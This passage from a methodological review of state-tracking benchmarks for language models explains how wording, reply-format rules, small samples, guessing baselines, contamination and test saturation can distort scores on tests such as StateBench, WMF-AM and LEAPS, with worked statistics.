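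A test can remove some of the ambiguity by separating what a user likes from what suits her situation. *PairPref* (2026) keeps the preference and the request fixed and changes only the circumstances, so that the preference should guide one answer and not the other. The user with the broken ankle, for example, would like running in both versions. *Adaptive Personalization Under Preference Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) records how openly the user signals each change and allows for subtle changes after which the old value is still valid.

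If the history doesn't settle a question, the answer key could accept a response that says so. By October, for example, asking the runner whether her ankle has healed would be better than suggesting a run or ruling one out. *MuSeToM* (2026), which tests judgements about whether an event changed a character's belief, compares yes-or-no questions with versions that add an option for insufficient information. It also varies the wording and includes both items that annotators agreed on unanimously and items they disputed.

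## What can make the scores misleading

Rewording the updates, changing the reply format or drawing a new set of questions can each shift the same model's state-tracking score by tens of percentage points. A model can also answer wrongly for reasons other than failing to track the state.

### The same stream in different words

StateBench allows a direct test of how wording affects scores because its program writes each stream in six formats: assignments in code, spreadsheet edits, painted cubes, people moving between rooms, coloured status lights, and RULER-style sentences. The table shows four steps of one stream in two of these formats.

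| Step | Spreadsheet | RULER style |
|---|---|---|
| Set B | Enter 11 in cell B1. | One of the special magic numbers for silver is: 5570834. |
| Copy B to the temporary variable | Copy the current contents of cell B1 into scratch cell. | The special magic number for temporary becomes the number currently assigned to silver. |
| Set A | Enter 38 in cell A1. | One of the special magic numbers for hollow is: 9580157. |
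| Copy C to A | Copy the current contents of cell C1 into cell A1. | The special magic number for hollow becomes the number currently assigned to golden. |

*A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* reports that models did much better on the RULER version than on spreadsheet edits, although the RULER version looks harder because it has longer numbers and scatters its lines through an unrelated essay. On streams where each variable keeps its first value, small models were nearly perfect in the RULER style and close to chance on spreadsheet edits. Models with seven billion parameters also stayed accurate on longer streams in the RULER style.

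A small model may do well on a write-once stream, where no value is ever updated, by treating it as a familiar retrieval task. Such a stream can be almost the same as the needle tests in RULER, and Yen and colleagues observe that developers of long-context models still rely mainly on recall tests such as RULER.

For the open models, the StateBench paper reports each model's best score across the six formats. A model that scored 95% in one format and 40, 35, 30, 25 and 20% in the others would be reported at 95%, although its average is 41%. The best score is a reasonable measure of whether a model can track the state in at least one wording, but a poor guide to how the model will do on someone's actual spreadsheet.

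Taking the best of six also raises the score of a model that only guesses. If a model's true accuracy is s in every format, and the errors in its six measured scores are independent, its highest score will on average be about

s + 1.27 × √(s(1 − s)/n),

where n is the number of questions per format. With five answer options and 100 questions, a guessing model would average 20% but have a best score of about 25%. The real effect is probably smaller, because all six formats describe the same streams. Since the bias is always upwards, the chance-level scores on general finite streams are more convincing than the high scores on easier ones.

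A model's best score can also hide a faulty format. The paper's example of the code format ends with A = 9, B = 58, C = 37 and D = 10, but replaying the assignments gives 10, 59, 38 and 11, the same answer as in the spreadsheet version. Each printed value is one too low, which may be only a misprint. If the test data had the same fault, a model that wrote the correct state would score zero in the code format, and its best score would come from another format.

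Researchers can avoid these problems by reporting the score for every format. If they want a single best score, they can choose the best format using one set of streams and measure its accuracy on a new set.

### The form of the reply

The rules for marking an answer can affect a score as much as the wording of the question. *Beyond Completion* (Hou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) introduced WMF-AM (Working Memory Fidelity–Active Manipulation), a short test in which a model adds up a series of changes without writing out any steps. In one item, Alice starts with 10 points, gains 5, loses 3 and gains 7, so the correct answer is 19.

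A revised version of the study tested 18 models, including several commercial ones, on 60 problems of this kind, and varied the instructions, the output limit and the marking rule. The table shows the share of all 1,080 replies that were marked correct.

| Instructions | Output limit | Marking rule | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 16 tokens | Reply must contain exactly one whole number | 32% |
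| Standard | 512 tokens | Reply must contain exactly one whole number | 32% |
| Standard | 512 tokens | Last whole number counts | 51% |
| Write out the steps | 512 tokens | Last whole number counts | 88% |

With the short limit on reply length, all of Claude Sonnet 4.5's replies were cut off, and it scored 0 out of 60. With the longer limit, it scored 60 when the last number in each reply was counted as its answer, but still 0 under the stricter rule, because its replies also contained other numbers. On a separate set of 30 problems with the short limit, changing only the wording of the prompt to a casual style raised its score from 0 to 27.

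A model that writes out its steps is doing an easier task, so the higher scores are not simply more accurate measurements of the same ability. Researchers who want to test tracking without written steps have good reason to reject replies that include them. But a rejected reply is different from a wrong total, so researchers should count the two separately and read some of the rejected replies themselves.

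An unexplained zero in a table of scores often comes from models failing to follow the required reply format. In the comparison tests that Yen and colleagues ran alongside LEAPS, every base model scored exactly zero on MRCR at every length, including models that scored above 95% on recall. The base models probably failed to begin their replies with the random string that MRCR requires.

### Finding the cause of a wrong answer

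Suppose a model reads the seven-step shelf stream and reports 44 items on shelf A instead of 52. It may have removed the 8 items twice (40 + 15 − 8 − 8 + 5 = 44), or it may have misread "Add 15" as "Add 7" (40 + 7 − 8 + 5 = 44). A test designer can choose the amounts so that common mistakes lead to different answers, but hundreds of updates allow too many combinations of mistakes to tell apart, so changing the test is a more reliable way to find the cause.

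| Possible cause | Control | Result that points to this cause |
|---|---|---|
| Missing an update | Supply only the relevant updates, in order | Accuracy rises sharply |
| Misreading an update | Ask about each update separately | Errors appear on single updates |
| Faulty arithmetic | Give the same sums as bare numbers | Errors remain |
| Applying updates in the wrong order | Compare with an equally long stream in which order doesn't matter | Errors occur mainly when order matters |
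| Running out of output | Count unfinished replies | Many replies have no final answer |

Supplying only the relevant updates both removes similar lines and shortens the text. A third version separates these effects by replacing the irrelevant updates with ordinary prose of the same length. If accuracy is higher with the prose than with the irrelevant updates, the similar lines were causing errors. If it rises further when the prose is removed, the length was causing errors too.

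The number of relevant updates should be tested separately from the length of the text. A researcher can keep the text at 64,000 tokens, for example, and include 50, 200 or 800 relevant updates, filling the remaining space with prose. Any decline in scores is then due to the extra updates, not length. To test the effect of length, the researcher can keep the number of updates at 50 and add more prose.

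Hou and colleagues used three controls to find out why models failed on WMF-AM, and the controls show how difficult it is to change only one thing. The first reduced the task to a single update. Thirteen of 15 models were nearly perfect, averaging 95.7%, but accuracy averaged only 15.1% with seven updates. A model that applied each update correctly 95.7% of the time, with independent mistakes, would still reach 73.5% after seven updates (0.957⁷), so single additions were not the main difficulty.

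The second control replaced additions with direct assignments of a colour, location or status, and average accuracy was 98%. Hou and colleagues take this as evidence that the difficulty comes from cumulative arithmetic and not from entity tracking in general. But direct assignments also remove the need to combine updates, because the latest one gives the answer. Swaps would be a better comparison, because they require a model to combine updates without doing arithmetic.

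In the third control, every change was immediately undone. Alice might gain 5 points and then lose 5, so her final score equalled her starting score. Fourteen of the 15 models did better on this version than on the main test. Yi 34B, for example, scored 100% rather than 25%. Hou and colleagues argue that a model must process each operation to confirm that it cancels, but a model that ignored all the updates and repeated the starting score would also get 100%. Adding one change that isn't undone, at an unpredictable point, would make the starting score the wrong answer.

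A model with a small context window can also appear to track state poorly. Yen and colleagues warn that some models score near zero at 128,000 tokens because the input and output together exceed their window. Based on the published means and standard deviations, the average z-score of a model that scored zero on all six state-tracking tasks would be −1.27. The base version of Qwen3-8B fell from −0.46 at 96,000 tokens to −1.26 at 128,000, so it had almost stopped giving usable answers. Its recall score at that length was zero.

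A text's length in tokens can differ between models because they use different tokenizers. Yen and colleagues measured length with Llama 3's tokenizer, and texts of 512,000 tokens by that measure were often more than 600,000 tokens long for the commercial models. Reporting the number of updates avoids this problem.

### Small samples and lucky guesses

LEAPS has 50 questions per task for each commercial model. If a model answers a share p of n independent questions correctly, the 95% margin of error is about

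1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n).

A score of 50% on 50 questions has a margin of error of 14 percentage points either way, so the true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 36% to 64%. With 300 questions, the number used for the open models, the margin falls to just under 6 points. Reducing it to 3 points takes more than 1,000 questions. A model that gets none of 50 questions right could still have a true success rate of nearly 6%.

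The difference between two models' scores carries the uncertainty of both. If one model scores 56% and the other 44% on separate sets of 50 questions, the difference is 12 points with a margin of about 19. Giving both models the same questions helps, because the comparison then depends only on the questions that one model gets right and the other gets wrong. If the first model alone is right on 8 questions and the second alone on 2, the margin falls to about 12 points, which is still too wide to rank the models.

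Questions about the same stream are worth less than questions about separate streams. The code-tracking task in LEAPS has up to five questions for each starting point in a project's history, and a model that loses track of that history may get all five wrong. If questions come in groups of m and the correlation within a group is r, then n questions carry about as much information as

n / (1 + (m − 1)r)

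independent ones. With groups of five and a correlation of 0.3, 50 questions are worth about 23. In the same way, writing one StateBench stream in six formats is useful for comparing formats but doesn't make it six independent streams.

One generated set of questions may also happen to suit a model. In their revised study, Hou and colleagues generated four sets with the same program and different random seeds, and GPT-4.1-mini's accuracy varied by 40 percentage points between them. The ranking of the models was steadier, with an average correlation of 0.82 between sets. A score from a single run on one set can therefore be far from the model's average even when the ranking is roughly right. Running the same questions several times measures only the variation that comes from randomness in the model's replies.

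Discarding refusals usually has a smaller effect. Yen and colleagues dropped questions that a commercial model refused to answer, which happened less than 4% of the time. If a model refused two of 50 questions (4%) and answered 24 of the other 48 correctly, it would score 50%, or 48% if refusals counted as wrong. The effect could be larger if one model refused most often on the longest or hardest texts, so the number of refusals should appear beside each score.

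Readers also need to know how well a guess would do. With five answer options, chance is 20%, and a common adjustment is

(score − chance) / (1 − chance),

which turns 60% into 50%. The adjustment assumes that a model either knows the answer or guesses blindly. In StateBench, each option is a complete final state, so a model that has tracked one variable out of sixteen may be able to rule out some options without tracking the rest. Asking the model to write the state removes this shortcut.

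An empty reply can score surprisingly well. In Yen and colleagues' results, four Qwen3 models had zero recall at 128,000 tokens, yet each scored exactly 29.0% on GraphWalks. One of them had scored 0.2% at 64,000 tokens. Most likely, the correct answer to about 29% of the questions was an empty list, so the models gained points when they stopped answering. As with the guessable coin counts in LEAPS, the best safeguard is to score a few deliberately useless strategies, including always giving an empty reply.

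### One ability or several

A single state-tracking average is easiest to interpret if models that do well on one task also do well on the others. To test whether they do, Yen and colleagues ranked 23 models, excluding open-weight thinking models, on each LEAPS task with texts of 96,000 tokens. They compared the rankings using Spearman's correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings, 0 for no relationship and −1 for opposite rankings.

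Most of the state-tracking tasks correlated moderately strongly with one another, except Cups, which correlated weakly with every other task in LEAPS. Several state-tracking tasks also correlated strongly with pattern-learning tasks. For example, models that were good at code tracking or the machine-learning development task also tended to be good at predicting chess moves and rock-paper-scissors.

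These results don't clearly separate the ability to track states from the ability to learn patterns. Yen and colleagues suggest the two may be intertwined. A simpler possibility is that stronger models do better at almost everything, which would make scores correlate even between tasks that need different skills. Comparing models of similar size and general ability would help distinguish these explanations.

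The weak correlations for cups may come from low scores. The average score was barely above chance at 96,000 tokens, which is near the difficult end of the range. If most models are guessing, their order is mostly luck and can't correlate strongly with any other ranking. Repeating the analysis on shorter texts, where the scores are more spread out, would show whether following swapped cups is a separate skill.

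With 23 models, the standard error of a correlation is about 0.21 if there is no true relationship, so a correlation has to exceed about 0.41 to be distinguishable from zero. The 12 tasks in LEAPS form 66 pairs, and about three pairs would pass that threshold by chance even if no tasks were related. The models also aren't fully independent, because many are versions of one another.

### Do synthetic streams predict real work?

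Real work rarely resembles the list of swaps in a synthetic test. Each line of the test usually describes one update in a fixed form, whereas people leave things out, contradict themselves and change their minds. An agent doing real work can also reopen a file or write a script when it loses track. A model could therefore fail a test about swapped cups and still be a capable assistant, or pass it and still misunderstand an email about a cancelled order.

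Hou and colleagues tried to answer this objection by comparing the WMF-AM scores of 20 open-weight models, from 0.5 to 35 billion parameters, with the models' scores on ten multi-step agent tasks. Each WMF-AM score averaged results for three, five and seven updates, over four sets of questions. The two rankings had a Kendall's τ of 0.612, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.360 to 0.814. Kendall's τ is the share of model pairs that both rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Ignoring ties, 0.612 means the rankings agreed on about 81% of pairs.

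A test with too many or too few updates can give models such similar scores that they can't be ranked. An earlier test called Minerva includes a similar task with 200 additions and subtractions, and all 20 models scored zero on it. Hou and colleagues chose much shorter series to spread the models out, and their scores ranged from 5 to 98%. But when the models wrote out their steps, nearly all of them scored at least 93%, so even seven updates were too few to separate them.

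Adjusting the depth makes a test better at ranking a particular group of models, but a 50% score no longer has a fixed meaning. Researchers should therefore report accuracy at each depth. They should also choose the depths by how widely the scores spread, before looking at the agent results. Choosing the depths that best match those results would exaggerate the relationship between test scores and agent results.

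A high WMF-AM score might simply mean that a model is larger or better in general. Hou and colleagues checked this with a 100-question test of general knowledge and reasoning.

| Relationship with agent scores | Kendall's τ |
|---|---|
| WMF-AM | 0.612 |
| General test | 0.428 |
| WMF-AM, after adjusting for the general test | 0.411 |
| WMF-AM, after adjusting for model size | 0.503 |
| WMF-AM, after adjusting for both | 0.389 |

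Overlap between the tests doesn't explain the correlation either. Three of the ten agent tasks depended heavily on state tracking, but the correlation was 0.623 on the other seven. It also stayed between 0.503 and 0.649 when Hou and colleagues left out one model family at a time.

Twenty models and ten tasks are a small basis for predicting performance on real work, and the adjusted results were exploratory. A model's WMF-AM score could also be a poor guide to its score on the agent tasks. DeepSeek-R1 14B had the highest WMF-AM score, 98%, but scored 0.7 on the agent tasks, while Gemma 2 9B scored 40% on WMF-AM and 0.9 on the agent tasks. DeepSeek-R1 is a reasoning model, so it may have written out steps that the test was supposed to exclude.

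The revised study weakens the case further. It compared 18 models' scores with their published results on the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a test of how well models use software tools. The correlation was 0.449 for cumulative tracking, with an interval from 0.042 to 0.836, and 0.716 for simple arithmetic questions. The difference was too uncertain to show that arithmetic predicted tool use better, but there was also no good evidence that tracking predicted anything arithmetic didn't. Cut-off replies may have affected the comparison, because cumulative tracking had a slightly higher correlation than arithmetic once the researchers removed the four models whose replies were mostly cut off.

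One argument for synthetic streams is that failures on realistic tests are harder to explain. When an agent breaks a project after forty edits, it may have lost track of a file, misunderstood the request or written bad code. A generated stream has one correct answer, and a researcher can change its settings one at a time. Yen and colleagues include both kinds of task in LEAPS for this reason. Scores on the synthetic tasks in LEAPS, except the cups task, correlated moderately well with scores on the tasks built from real commits. The StateBench paper's analysis of CruxEval found long chains of dependent updates in some real code, but the paper leaves open where such chains occur in other kinds of text.

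A synthetic stream can show which kinds of update a model fails to combine and at what stream length, but existing evidence doesn't establish that a higher score will make an agent more reliable. A better test of this link would collect failures from agents doing ordinary work, identify those that came from acting on an outdated state, and check whether tracking scores predict these failures better than they predict others.

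### Memorised answers, practice and ageing

New random seeds and recent commits protect a test from memorised answers at first, but once researchers publish a fixed set of questions, later models can be trained on them. Comparing a model's scores on the published set and on a newly generated one can reveal memorisation, which would raise only the first score.

Using new questions does not prevent misleading scores if a model has trained on other questions from the same program. Ai2's small GDN models, which trained on StateBench streams, stayed accurate for longer than the frontier models on soluble streams, but this does not show that they are better at following events in general. A developer who trained a model this way before a public test would get a high score without copying any of its questions.

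Practice of this kind may still teach a useful skill. Researchers can check by testing the model on formats, kinds of update and lengths that were absent from its training. If a model that practised on RULER-style sentences can then follow spreadsheet edits, it has learned something more general than the wording of the test. Keeping part of the generator private would allow such comparisons after the rest has become public.

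Even without contamination, a fixed-length test soon stops distinguishing the best models. The shortest texts in LEAPS were already too easy for the commercial models when Yen and colleagues released it. In the revised study by Hou and colleagues, 12 of the 18 models solved all 60 problems when they could write out the steps.

A test stays useful for longer if its streams can be lengthened as models improve. Researchers can report the number of relevant updates at which accuracy falls to 50%, rather than accuracy at one length. That number can rise from seven to 700, and results stay comparable as long as the kinds of update, the wording and the rules for replying stay the same. Eventually the stream fills the context window, and the designer has to shorten the descriptions, make a larger share of the updates relevant or use updates that are harder to combine.
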